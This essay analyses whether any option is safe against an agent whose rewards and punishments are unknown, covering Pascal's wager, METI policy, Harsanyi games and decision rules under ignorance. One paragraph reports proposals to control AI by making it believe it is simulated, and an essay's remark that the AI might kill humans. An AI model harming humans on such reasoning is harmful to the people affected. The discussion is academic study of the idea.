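# Is there a safe option against an agent whose rewards and punishments are unknown?

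## The two claims and the decision they concern

The result of a choice sometimes depends on another agent, such as a god, a stranger who has made a threat, or a civilisation around another star. The agent may reward or punish what you do, and sometimes nobody has any experience of which conduct it rewards. People in this position tend to look for the safe option, and two claims count against doing so. The first is that there is no safe option when nobody knows what the agent rewards and punishes. The second, stronger claim is that looking for safety may itself be the most dangerous choice.

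### The unknown judge

A rumour reaches your village that a judge is coming. People say the judge wants every household to keep a lamp burning through the night, and will reward or punish each one accordingly. You can comply or ignore the demand. Nobody has ever seen this judge pass judgement or can trace the rumour to its source, and for all anyone can tell, the judge wants the lamps out.

*Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) lays out problems of this kind as a table. The rows are the options, or actions open to the person choosing. The columns are states of the world, the circumstances that determine what each option leads to. Each cell holds the consequence of one option in one state. A payoff is a number that replaces a consequence and represents how good or bad it is for the person choosing.

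What should the columns be in the judge's case? "The judge rewards you" and "the judge punishes you" are the tempting answer, and they will not do. The statistician Leonard Savage, to whom Bradley credits the standard form of the table, required that nothing you do should affect which column is the true one. Whether the judge punishes you plainly does depend on what you do. The rule by which the judge decides does not, provided the judge settled on it before you acted. So each column has to stand for one complete rule, with a response to every option, and an agent type is a rule of this kind. If a reward is worth 10 to you, a punishment −10, and lamp oil costs nothing, the table looks like this:

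| | Rewards lit lamps, punishes dark houses | Punishes lit lamps, rewards dark houses | Rewards everyone | Punishes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Ignore** | −10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

These four columns are the only possible ones, because two possible responses to each of two options give 2 × 2 = 4 complete rules. If the judge could also leave a household alone, there would be three responses and nine rules. In general, *r* possible responses to each of *n* options give *r* to the power *n* complete rules, or agent types. Three possible responses to each of ten kinds of conduct give 59,049 rules, a list that is long but could still be written out.

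### Risk and ignorance

Now suppose a hundred other villages have kept records of visits from similar judges. Seventy of the judges rewarded lit lamps and punished dark houses, and thirty did the reverse. You can then give the first column a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its column. Complying has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and ignoring has an expected value of −4. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected value. A decision with known probabilities like these is called a decision under risk.

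Without the records, you can't do the calculation. An encyclopedia article, *Pascal's Wager*, illustrates this with a magician's coin that might be normal, two-headed, two-tailed or biased to any degree. Someone who knows nothing more about the coin may decline to assign any probability to heads. You are in the same state of ignorance about the judge, because you can list the agent types but have no probabilities for them.

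The article on the wager calls a choice without probabilities a decision under "uncertainty". Bradley uses that word only when the person can at least judge how probable each state is, and uses "ignorance" when nothing is known about the states. He also warns that authors draw these lines in different places. One could give each of the four agent types a probability of one quarter and treat the case as a decision under risk. Whether ignorance justifies doing so is disputed, and both claims depend on the answer.

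### Nature, agents and adversaries

A table like the one above has the same form whether its columns describe a mind or traffic conditions. In Bradley's example, you must choose between walking to an appointment, which is worth −1 whatever happens, and taking a bus, which is worth 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected value of −0.5, so you should take it. Traffic has no preference about what you choose, and decision theorists call an opponent of this kind "nature". We learn about nature by counting cases and understanding causes.

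An agent with aims of its own, by contrast, responds to what you do because of something it wants, which may have very little to do with you. A customs officer who searches your bag is looking for contraband and doesn't care whether you miss your train. If you know what the officer wants, you can often predict the search without knowing how often officers have searched bags before. Bradley leaves to game theory the cases where the uncertain events are other agents' actions, although he expects many of the basic lessons to carry over.

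An adversary wants you to lose. In one respect it is the easiest of these agents to deal with, because you know it will respond with whatever is worst for you. If you learned that the judge was an adversary with a free hand, you could cross out three columns of the table and keep "punishes everyone". Assuming the worst about the judge therefore means claiming to know a good deal about it. People who reason from the worst case, as in maximin (the rule of picking the option whose worst payoff is highest), can easily miss this because they usually think they are admitting how little they know.

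If the judge is unknown, you cannot tell which of these you face. There may be no judge, only a storm that will flatten every house in the valley, and the storm would have the same payoffs as a judge who punishes everyone.

### The first claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the argument for the first claim runs as follows.

1. We have no experience of the agent.
2. So we cannot exclude any rule by which it might reward and punish.
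3. So for each option, some agent type punishes that option as severely as the agent could punish any option.
4. So no option is safe.

The first premise only describes the case. The argument depends mostly on the step from there to line 2, which assumes that only experience of an agent could exclude a rule. A speaker in a dialogue in Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) defends a similar assumption. He argues that we can predict people because experience has taught us how human intentions are connected, so knowing one helps us infer others. A deity, he says, belongs to no kind that we have met, and our mistake is to put ourselves in its place and assume that it will do what we would have thought reasonable. He concludes that the religious hypothesis gives us "no reward or punishment expected or dreaded" beyond what practice and observation have already taught us.

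The *Enquiry* is an early source for the premise that we can infer nothing about punishments beyond our experience, but a poor one for the conclusion that no option is safe. Hume's speaker concludes from the premise that we should stop dreading such punishments and live by the ordinary standards of common life, whereas a defender of the first claim concludes that we cannot rule any punishment out. Having no reason to expect a punishment is different from having no reason to rule it out, and we can lack both reasons at once. I may have no reason to believe that there is a bull in a field and no reason to believe that there isn't one, and the disagreement is over whether I should then climb the fence.

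The table supports the step from line 2 to line 3, since both rows contain a −10 and no cell is lower. But the step works only because the judge can punish both kinds of conduct equally hard. If the judge could burn down dark houses but only scold the owners of lit ones, no rule could make complying as bad as the worst outcome of ignoring. Line 3 therefore follows only if "any rule" includes every pairing of an option with a punishment, up to the most severe. Someone who knows something about what the agent can do, but nothing about what it wants, may not have to accept that.

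Line 4 follows if a safe option is one that cannot end in the worst punishment, but it might not follow on a looser meaning of "safe". The argument also doesn't show that the judge is likely to punish anyone, or that all options are equally good, because every line after the first concerns what we cannot rule out.

### Two readings of the second claim

The word "may" in the second claim is ambiguous. On one reading, the claim is that caution could turn out worst, because under at least one agent type not yet excluded, the cautious option brings the worst payoff and a bolder one would have done better. If lighting the lamp is the cautious option, the second column of the table describes such a type.

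On the other reading, the claim is a comparison: caution is worse than boldness. The comparison covers all the columns together, so no single column can establish it. For every judge who punishes lit lamps and rewards dark houses, the table also contains one who does the opposite. Defending the comparison, unlike the possibility, requires either a way to weigh the columns against each other or a reason to think that agents punish cautious conduct more often, or harder, than bold conduct. Because the same sentence can express both claims, it is easy to argue for the possibility and then talk as if one had established the comparison.

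People can also disagree about which option is cautious. You may think it prudent to light a lamp, because it is worth using a little oil to avoid displeasing a judge, while your neighbour may think it prudent to sit in the dark and attract no attention. "Cautious" describes what a person is trying to achieve with an option, not how the judge will respond to it.

The judge may also care about motives. Some people will light a lamp because they honour the judge, and others only to be safe. If the judge can tell them apart, the table needs three rows (comply out of respect, comply for safety, ignore) and eight columns, one for each way of assigning reward or punishment to the three rows. In exactly one column the judge punishes only those who complied for safety, and in exactly one other the judge rewards only them.

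Religious philosophy offers an example of a judge who prefers the incautious. The philosopher Randolph Feezell draws attention to a passage near the end of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, in which the character Philo supposes for a moment that the deity does take offence at human follies. Philo says that the followers of most popular superstitions would then fare badly, and that only the sceptics, who try to suspend judgement on such matters, would have a claim to indulgence. It is hard to deny that this is possible. But Philo claims more than that, on the grounds that it would be absurd for a deity to have a human appetite for applause. He may be right, but this is a belief about the agent's character, and someone in complete ignorance is supposed to have no such beliefs.

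### Where the claims come up

The best-known setting is Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because there is much to gain if God exists and little to lose if not. People have since used the same reasoning in discussions unrelated to religion.

One of these concerns messages to other civilisations. Astronomers distinguish SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence by listening, from METI, the deliberate sending of messages. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale ‘Messaging’, and the Need for International Debate*, ask for a moratorium on sending and recommend listening instead, which they describe as having "no innate risk". A review of the field, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), reports an argument from game theory that a civilisation does best to remain undetected, and so out of reach of a more capable one. Both positions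 treat one option as safe, but not everyone in the field agrees. The programme of a 2017 METI International workshop lists a talk by Alan Penny of the University of St Andrews called "The Dangers in Doing SETI and in Not Doing METI". That title places danger in both listening and not sending, the two things Billingham and Benford recommend.

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, defines the value of sending messages as *p* × *M* − *C*, where *p* is the probability that another civilisation detects us, *M* is the expected value to us of its response, and *C* is the cost of transmitting. Nobody knows whether *M* is positive or negative, and he describes three policies based on different assumptions about it. "Precautionary malevolence" takes *M* to be negative, which favours silence. "Assumed benevolence" takes it to be zero or more, which favours sending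 if the cost is low enough. "Preliminary neutrality" sets it at zero, so the value of sending a message is −*C*.

Haqq-Misra also offers a proof that no information short of an actual detection could settle the sign of *M*, which would formalize the step from line 1 to line 2, but the proof fails. It rests on Alan Turing's result that no single method can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. Haqq-Misra shows that the question about *M* can be restated as a question about whether a certain program stops, but easy questions can be restated that way too. A proof would have to show that anyone who could answer the question about *M* could also solve Turing's problem. That leaves a reasonable but informal argument, which he takes from Penny, that contact might help or harm us on the largest scale and that we can't tell which before it happens.

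The claims appear again in the debate over whether our world is a computer simulation. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 remark that people in a simulation would have to consider whether their simulators will reward or punish their actions, "perhaps using moral criteria". But the criteria might not be moral. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that anyone who might be living in a simulation has some reason to worry less about the future and other people, and to try harder to be fun to watch. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, cites Hanson's advice and observes that the implications of believing in a simulation depend on the simulation's purpose.

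Habdank would like artificial intelligences to believe that they are inside a simulation and must not harm humanity. He therefore stipulates that the simulator runs the world to get training data from human lives. Given this stipulation, the AI has an obvious cautious option, which is to do no harm, because it cannot see how much harm to humans the simulator will tolerate. An online essay, *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, considers a similar hope without stipulating a purpose, and finds no particular reason why the imagined simulators should favour AIs that treat us well. The essay adds that some alien might, for all the AI knows, be upset if the AI did not kill the humans.

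## What it takes for an option to be safe

Whether the first claim is true depends partly on what "safe" means. People who call an option safe may mean that it can't turn out too badly, that its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other option, or only that it is what they were already doing. One option rarely has all three properties.

### Meanings of "safe"

Suppose you now know that the judge coming to your village is one of two types, one who likes light and one who likes darkness, and that neither pursues people who leave for the night. Your house is usually dark. You could light every lamp, light one lamp, carry on as usual, walk across the valley to sleep at your cousin's, or pay for a room at an inn.

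| | Likes light | Likes darkness | Security level | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light every lamp** | 10 | −10 | −10 | 14 |
| **Light one lamp** | 5 | −5 | −5 | 9 |
| **Carry on as usual** | −10 | 4 | −10 | 20 |
| **Go to your cousin's** | −3 | −3 | −3 | 13 |
| **Go to the inn** | −6 | −6 | −6 | 16 |

An option's security level is the lowest payoff in its row. If you choose that option, you will get at least that payoff whichever type the judge is.

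*A tolerable security level.* You may call an option safe if its security level is no worse than the largest loss you could tolerate. If you can tolerate a loss of 5, lighting one lamp and going to your cousin's are both safe. No option is safe if you can tolerate only 2, and every option is safe if you can tolerate 10. An online guide, *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, describes a rule of this kind, under which you discard every option that breaks a fixed limit in any state, then choose among the rest by some other standard. With a limit of 5, you would light one lamp if you preferred high rewards.

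Your cousin's house has the *highest security level*, at −3. Every finite table has at least one option with the highest security level, even if every option could end in your death. So showing that one option has a better worst case than the others doesn't refute the first claim, because that worst case may still be more than you can bear.

*Superdominance.* One option superdominates another if its worst payoff is at least as good as the other's best, and it does strictly better in at least one case. Your cousin's house and lighting one lamp both superdominate the inn, because their worst payoffs are −3 and −5, while the inn's best is −6. Ordinary dominance compares two options column by column, but superdominance also compares them across columns, so it holds even if your choice affects which column is the true one. An option that superdominated all the others would be an easy choice, but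 there is none here. For instance, your cousin's house doesn't superdominate lighting one lamp, because one lamp could bring 5.

*Low regret.* The regret of option *a* under agent type *t* is *u*\*(*t*) − *u*(*a*, *t*), where *u*(*a*, *t*) is the option's payoff and *u*\*(*t*) is the highest payoff any option has under that type. Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Lighting one lamp has regrets of 10 − 5 = 5 and 4 − (−5) = 9, and its largest regret, 9, is the lowest of any option in the table. Your cousin's house does worse, because with a judge who likes light you would have missed a payoff of 10 and spent the evening walking. Savage's rule and maximin would agree if the best payoff were the same under both types, since every regret would then be that payoff minus the option's own.

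Staying as you are has the largest regret in this table and shares the lowest security level, though many people would feel that they had taken no risk by doing it. You can also identify this option without the table, because it depends only on what you already do. If you had moved into a house where lamps always burned at night, staying as you are would mean lighting them, even though the judge was the same.

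People sometimes call an option safe if it keeps them from doing worse than everyone else. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2018) imagine duck hunters running from a bear towards a bend, beyond which the road may be wet or dry. A hunter who sprints covers 1 unit on a wet road and 9 on a dry one, a hunter who hustles covers 3 on a wet road and 6 on a dry one, and a hunter who jogs covers 2 on either. Hustling is the only option that is never the slowest, so the bear always catches somebody else. If nobody could jog, hustling would be the slowest option on a dry road. This kind of safety therefore depends heavily on what else people might do, including options like jogging that no sensible person would choose. It is more useful against a bear that stops after catching one hunter than against a judge who may punish the whole village.

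### Where maximin comes from

Maximin picks the option with the highest security level, which is the option *a* that achieves

max over *a* of [ min over *t* of *u*(*a*, *t*) ].

The rule is to choose the row whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs in the judge's table are −10, −5, −10, −3 and −6, so under this rule you would go to your cousin's.

The idea comes from John von Neumann's theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. As Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive*, under the central theorem, which he published in 1928, one player can guarantee an expected gain of at least some amount, and the other can limit his expected loss to that same amount, even if each knows the other's strategy. Your opponent in such a game is an adversary, so it makes sense to judge an option by its worst payoff.

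The statistician Abraham Wald applied the rule to problems without an opponent, such as whether to accept a batch of goods when you don't know how many are defective. Nature takes the opponent's place. Wald's article *Statistical Decision Functions* begins with theorems about two-person zero-sum games and then applies them to statistics. His 1950 book of the same name defines the risk of a procedure as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of making observations, and considers the procedure whose greatest risk is smallest. Wald calls the rule minimax because he counts losses instead of gains. He thinks the rule is generally reasonable when a probability distribution over the states "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

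That sounds like our situation with the judge, though it is disputed whether someone who faces no enemy should choose as if they had one. A more basic difficulty is that Wald's method doesn't need probabilities but does need payoffs. He treats the loss from each decision in each state as "a datum of the problem", and a manufacturer who tests a batch of goods usually does know what it would cost to ship a bad one. Where the numbers are hard to find, Wald suggests counting every correct decision as 0 and every wrong one as 1, but you still have to know which decisions would be wrong in which states. If you don't know whether the judge wants light or darkness, you can list both possibilities and say which decision would be wrong under each, but only if you know what would be good or bad for you under them.

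### Not knowing what the other person wants

You and a stranger are fishing on a small lake, and each of you can go to the north shore or the south shore. Fish are harder to catch if you both choose the same shore, and you know how many you would catch in each case.

| | Stranger fishes south | Stranger fishes north |
|---|---|---|
| **A: you fish north** | 3 | 1 |
| **B: you fish south** | 0 | 4 |

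You don't know whether the stranger wants fish, wants company, or wants to spoil your day, but you can see that A guarantees you one fish and B doesn't guarantee you anything.

You can do better than A by leaving the choice to chance. Game theorists call a plan that picks among options with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. Suppose you fish north with probability *p*. If the stranger fishes south, your expected catch is 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*. If the stranger fishes north, it is 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting 3*p* = 4 − 3*p* gives *p* = 2/3 and an expected catch of 2. So if you roll a die and go north on 1 to 4 and south on 5 or 6, your expected catch is two fish whatever the stranger does.

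Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, calls this a safety-level strategy. If A gives you *a* or *b* depending on the other player's move, and B gives you *c* or *d*, his formula for the probability of choosing A is (*d* − *c*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*), provided that neither option alone gives the best guarantee. For the lake this is 4/6. The formula uses only your own payoffs, so you can get the guarantee without knowing what the stranger wants.

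Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)*, considers how to protect public infrastructure against attackers whose motives "may deviate from our imagination to an arbitrary extent". He lists what an attacker could do instead of guessing the motives, and assumes that the defender knows how likely each amount of damage is for each pair of defence and attack. He then looks for the defence with the best guarantee against the whole list.

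If you don't know what the stranger wants, you lose the chance to beat the guarantee. If you learned that the stranger always fishes south, you would go north and catch three fish. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) observes that a maximin strategy can bring significantly less than you could have had against a rational opponent, although this doesn't happen in two-player zero-sum games. How much you give up depends on the game, and sometimes it is very little. Tennenholtz discusses an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which your first option brings 2 or 4 and your second brings 6 or 0, depending on the other player's move. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing theirs alone, in which you use each option half the time and expect 3. If the other player abandons the equilibrium and always makes the second move, you can expect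 only 2. If you instead use your first option three quarters of the time, you can expect 3 whatever the other player does.

The guarantee of two fish has two conditions, the first of which is that the stranger cannot foresee how the die will fall. The stranger may know that you go north two times in three, but a stranger who sees which path you take can follow you every time. You would then catch one fish in the north and none in the south, an average of two thirds of a fish. Choosing A outright would have been better. The guarantee therefore fails against a god who knows everything, because such a god would know how the die will fall.

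The mixed strategy also guarantees only an average catch. If the stranger fishes south and the die sends you there too, you go home with nothing. This matters little if you fish every day, and Rass assumes a defender who can act repeatedly. But if you will starve without a fish tonight, north is the safer choice because you are sure to catch one there. The mixed strategy has a higher guaranteed expected catch but a worse worst case, so whether it is safe depends on whether you can tolerate a night without food.

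A guaranteed payoff can still be a bad one. The worst the stranger can do is fish beside you, whereas the judge may be able to burn down your house. In the original choice between complying with the demand and ignoring it, the payoffs were 10 and −10. If you knew that the judge either rewards lit lamps and punishes dark houses or does the reverse, you could toss a coin to decide whether to light your lamp. This would guarantee you an expected payoff of 0, as long as the judge cares only about lamps and not about coin-tossing. But if the judge might punish everyone, the coin guarantees only −10, the same as either option does without it.

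### Not knowing your own payoffs

Now suppose that you have never fished this lake. The fish on either shore may be food or poison, and you can't tell whether the stranger's company would help or harm you. The expressions 3*p* and 4 − 3*p* came from numbers you no longer have, so you can't solve for *p*. Learning everything about the stranger's wishes wouldn't help, because even if you knew for certain that the stranger would fish south today, you still wouldn't know where to go.

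You can have either kind of ignorance without the other, though they are easy to confuse with the judge because what the judge wants largely settles what the judge will do to you. One villager may know that the judge can do no more than fine a household a penny, but not which households will have to pay. That villager's worst outcome is tolerable whatever the judge wants. Another may know that the judge approves of lamps, but not whether approval brings a purse of gold or a lifetime of compulsory service at the judge's court.

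*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) draws the same distinction between uncertainty about opponents and uncertainty about your own payoffs. It studies uncertain payoffs with a model that Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced in 2006. As *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) explains, players in that model have no probabilities for their possible payoffs. They know only that the payoffs lie in a given set, and each prepares for the worst case in it. This makes the maximin calculation possible again, but it assumes that you know the set.

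How much does that help? Crespi and colleagues measure uncertainty with a number δ between 0 and 1. At 0 you know your payoffs exactly, at 1 they could be anything in the largest set, and in between the set shrinks towards a single estimate. We can apply this to the lake. Let the estimates be the original catches, and let the largest set allow every payoff between −10 and 10, since the fish may be poisonous. A payoff that you estimate at *v* could then be as low as (1 − δ) × *v* − 10δ, which gives these guarantees:

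| δ | A | B | A with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | −5 | −4 |
| 0.9 | −8.9 | −9 | −8.8 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The die keeps its advantage over A as long as you know anything about your payoffs, but the advantage is only 1 − δ. At δ = 1, all three ways of choosing guarantee only the worst payoff in the set. If you can't put a lower limit on the payoffs in the set, the options have no security levels to compare.

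### Harsanyi's games and the missing prior

Game theorists have a standard way to analyse a player whose preferences the others don't know, which the economist John Harsanyi published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) describes two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. What the first firm should charge depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm expects the first's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first expects, and so on without end.

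Harsanyi stops this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that assigns each player a type, which fixes the player's payoffs and beliefs. Each player knows their own type but not the other's. Everyone knows the probability of each combination of types, and this shared distribution is called a common prior. The firms now know the rules of the game, including the lottery, but have seen only part of the lottery's result. Game theory already had methods for such games.

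The villagers with records of earlier judges are in much the same position, since they have probabilities for a judge they have never met.

The method also works when you don't know your own payoffs. If a payoff depends on something no player knows, Harsanyi replaces that payoff with its average over the possible values. Suppose sharing the north shore with the stranger would bring you either 10 or −8, and you consider these equally likely. You write the average, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, in the cell and do the calculation for the lake as before.

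But you can't take this average without probabilities, and Harsanyi's method supplies none. He assumes that every player assigns probabilities to whatever they don't know and then maximises their expected payoff, which he calls the Bayesian hypothesis. If you have no probabilities for the judge's types, you don't satisfy this assumption. Crespi and colleagues therefore say that the model shows how players handle risk, but doesn't cover players who can't settle on a single probability distribution.

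An unknown god or a distant civilisation is unlikely to share our prior, but allowing for different priors doesn't remove the problem. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* separates consistent games, in which everyone's probabilities could come from one common distribution, from inconsistent games, in which they could not. Harsanyi credits another game theorist, Reinhard Selten, with a version of the model that covers inconsistent games. That version still requires each player to hold some probabilities, though these may differ between players.

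Harsanyi might answer that you do have probabilities for the judge, even if you aren't aware of them. He defines a person's subjective probabilities by that person's choices, so if you would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize, you count as thinking rain more likely. But you are asking about the judge because you don't know what to choose, and you can't infer your probabilities from a choice you haven't made. You could look instead at smaller choices, such as which bets you would accept about what the judge likes, but you may well refuse both a bet on light and a bet on darkness at the same odds.

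## Why complete ignorance leaves the options tied

Without probabilities for the agent types, you need a decision rule that doesn't use them. Decision theorists have proposed several, and they often disagree. But if nothing you know distinguishes one option from another, all the rules rate the options equally. This is the best formal argument for the first claim.

### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

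Under maximin you compare options by their worst payoffs, and under Savage's rule, usually known as minimax regret, by their largest regrets. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule in 1951 that takes account of the best payoff as well. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, you choose a weight for the best payoff and give the remaining weight to the worst. If the weight on the best payoff is α, a number between 0 and 1, the option's score is

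α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff).

At α = 0 this is maximin, and a higher α makes you more optimistic. Under the Laplace rule, you give every type the same probability, so an option's expected value is the average of its row, and you choose the option with the highest average.

The rules led to different choices when you knew that the judge was one of two types and that neither would pursue you across the valley. Under maximin you would go to your cousin's, and under minimax regret you would light one lamp. Under the Laplace rule, lighting every lamp and lighting one lamp tied for best, with an average of 0. Under Hurwicz's rule you would go to your cousin's if α was below 0.2, light one lamp if it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and light every lamp if it was above 0.5.

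In the original problem, with two options and four types of judge, the scores are as follows:

| | Worst payoff | Hurwicz score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | −10 | 20α − 10 | 20 | 0 |
| **Ignore** | −10 | 20α − 10 | 20 | 0 |

### Why the rules agree

This agreement does not depend on the number 10. The following derivation is new to this report and uses only the definitions of the rules.

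For any two options *a* and *b*, every agent type *t* has a mirror type *t*′, which treats *a* as *t* treats *b*, *b* as *t* treats *a*, and every other option as *t* does. If a judge rewards lit lamps and punishes dark houses, its mirror punishes lit lamps and rewards dark houses. A judge who rewards everyone is its own mirror. Given a finite list of agent types, with no type listed twice, your ignorance is symmetric if the list contains the mirror of every type on it, whichever two options you pick.

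1. The mirror of a mirror is the original type. So if you go through the list and replace each type with its mirror, you get the same list in a different order.
2. By definition, *u*(*b*, *t*′) = *u*(*a*, *t*). So the rows for *a* and *b* contain the same payoffs, each the same number of times.
3. Two such rows have the same lowest payoff, the same highest payoff and the same average. So *a* and *b* tie under maximin, Hurwicz's rule and the Laplace rule.
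4. Mirroring only rearranges the payoffs within a column, so the best payoff in the column stays the same: *u*\*(*t*′) = *u*\*(*t*). The regret of *b* under *t*′ is therefore *u*\*(*t*) − *u*(*a*, *t*), which is the regret of *a* under *t*. So the two options also have the same largest regret, and they tie under minimax regret.

Since *a* and *b* could be any two options, all the options tie. They also share a security level, so either all of them are safe or none are. None are safe if the judge's worst punishment is more than you can tolerate.

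The list of all complete rules is always symmetric, provided that each reward and punishment is worth the same to you whatever you did to receive it. If the list contains every rule, it contains every rule's mirror. (Critics of Pascal's wager use a similar exchange when they set a god who punishes belief against the god who rewards it.)

Tossing a coin lowers your largest expected regret from 20 to 10 if the judge cares only about lamps. But if the judge may also reward or punish you for tossing a coin, tossing is a third option, and all three tie.

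### Symmetry as an axiom

If you don't like any of these four rules, you can still ask what any reasonable rule would have to be like. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies such rules through the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, symmetry, requires that your ranking of the options not depend on how you label the options or the states.

Symmetry alone produces the tie for any rule that disregards labels. Suppose such a rule ranks complying above ignoring. If we swap the names of the two options, and then the names of the two judges who treat them differently, we get the original table back. But the rule must now rank ignoring above complying, because the option that was called "comply" is now called "ignore". The rule can't give both rankings for the same table.

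This shows only that neither option is better. They might be impossible to compare, as a career in law and a career in music might be, rather than equally good. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers this possibility but sees no rational basis for it when two options differ only in which of two states brings which payoff, because each option's advantage in one state equals the other option's advantage in the other state.

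Symmetry alone doesn't tell you what to do when the options aren't mirror images of each other. Another of Milnor's axioms, column duplication, says that splitting a state into two identical states should change nothing. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) aims to describe a person with no prior information that singles out any state, and it does not assume a fixed list of states. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates its central theorem. If your choices are consistent when options come and go, you never reject an option for one that is no better in any state, and you accept both symmetry and column duplication, then only the best and worst payoffs of each option can matter to you.

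An example shows how such mild conditions lead to so strong a result, and why one might object. Suppose the judge likes either light or darkness, and a judge who likes darkness may or may not have a beard. You can comply, ignore, or comply and leave a comb as a gift. A bearded judge who likes darkness is so pleased with the comb that you get a reward anyway. The other judges have no use for the comb, and it costs you nothing.

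| | Likes light | Likes darkness, bearded | Likes darkness, clean-shaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Ignore** | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Comply and leave a comb** | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Before you thought about beards, complying brought 10 or −10 and ignoring brought −10 or 10, so by symmetry they tied. The beard makes no difference to either option, so by column duplication they still tie. If you swap the payoffs of ignoring in the first and last columns, you get the payoffs of leaving a comb, so by symmetry those two options also tie. So complying and leaving a comb is no better than complying alone. An option that brought 10, 3 and −10 would lie between these two, so it would have to tie with them too. In general, only an option's best and worst payoffs can affect how it ranks.

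### The objection from dominance

But leaving the comb *is* better, because it is never worse than merely complying and is better by 20 against one of the judges. The principle that you should prefer such an option, called strong statewise dominance, is hard to give up.

Gustafsson uses the same steps to prove that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- **Transitivity.** If *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*.
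- **Expansion consistency.** Adding another option doesn't change how *x* and *y* compare.
- **Pairwise state symmetry.** If *x* and *y* are the only options and differ only by an exchange of two states, neither more probable than the other, they are equally good.
- **State-individuation invariance.** Splitting a state into two duplicates doesn't change how *x* and *y* compare.
- **Strong statewise dominance.**

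So every rule must violate at least one of these conditions. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate dominance. Minimax regret also violates expansion consistency, because a new option can change the best payoff from which you measure regret. The Laplace rule satisfies dominance but violates invariance under splitting. People usually treat this as the decisive objection to it, but Gustafsson replies that the objection would exclude every plausible rule.

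Maskin's refinements of the theory also give up invariance under splitting. Instead, he requires you to disregard any state in which all the options have the same payoff, such as one in which the judge punishes everyone. He also finds it odd to measure payoffs with axioms about probabilities in a theory for people who have none. If you can only rank payoffs from worse to better, his conditions, which include strong dominance, leave two rules. Under lexicographic maximin, you compare the worst payoffs first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on. Under lexicographic maximax, you start from the best payoffs and work down. A further condition, weak pessimism, excludes lexicographic maximax by requiring only that you sometimes choose an option whose best payoff is lower than that of an option you reject.

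Pettigrew proposes another rule in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*. You order an option's payoffs from worst to best and give each position its own weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If every weight is above zero, the rule satisfies strong dominance, and you leave out the comb. Equal weights give the Laplace rule.

None of this helps you choose between complying and ignoring. Under symmetric ignorance, both options have the same payoffs the same number of times, so their worst payoffs are equal, as are their second worst, and so on. They therefore tie under Maskin's rules and Pettigrew's. Gustafsson observes that the main rivals of the Laplace rule all satisfy pairwise state symmetry, whatever other conditions they violate. The dominance objection is a good reason to doubt that only the best and worst payoffs count, but it doesn't break the tie.

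### What a small cost does

Suppose now that lamp oil costs 1, and the judge's reward and punishment are worth 100 and −100. Complying brings 99 from a judge who likes light and −101 from one who likes darkness, while ignoring brings −100 and 100. Adding the judges who treat everyone alike gives this table:

| | Rewards lit lamps, punishes dark houses | Punishes lit lamps, rewards dark houses | Rewards everyone | Punishes everyone |
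|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 99 | −101 | 99 | −101 |
| **Ignore** | −100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

The scores no longer tie:

| | Worst payoff | Hurwicz score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | −101 | 200α − 101 | 201 | −1 |
| **Ignore** | −100 | 200α − 100 | 199 | 0 |

Ignoring wins under all four rules only because the oil costs 1. It would still win if the judge could reward or punish you a million times as heavily, because the judge's possible responses would still cancel out. With more options, the one with the lowest known cost would win. If you like to read in the evening and the lamp is worth more to you than the oil, lighting it would be the better choice.

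So what you do still matters, even though the first claim is true. When you know nothing about the judge, ordinary considerations decide the matter, which gives some support to Hume's speaker, who wanted us to live by the ordinary standards of common life. But ignoring the judge still isn't safe, because it could bring −100. If that would ruin you, then either option could ruin you, though one is slightly less burdensome.

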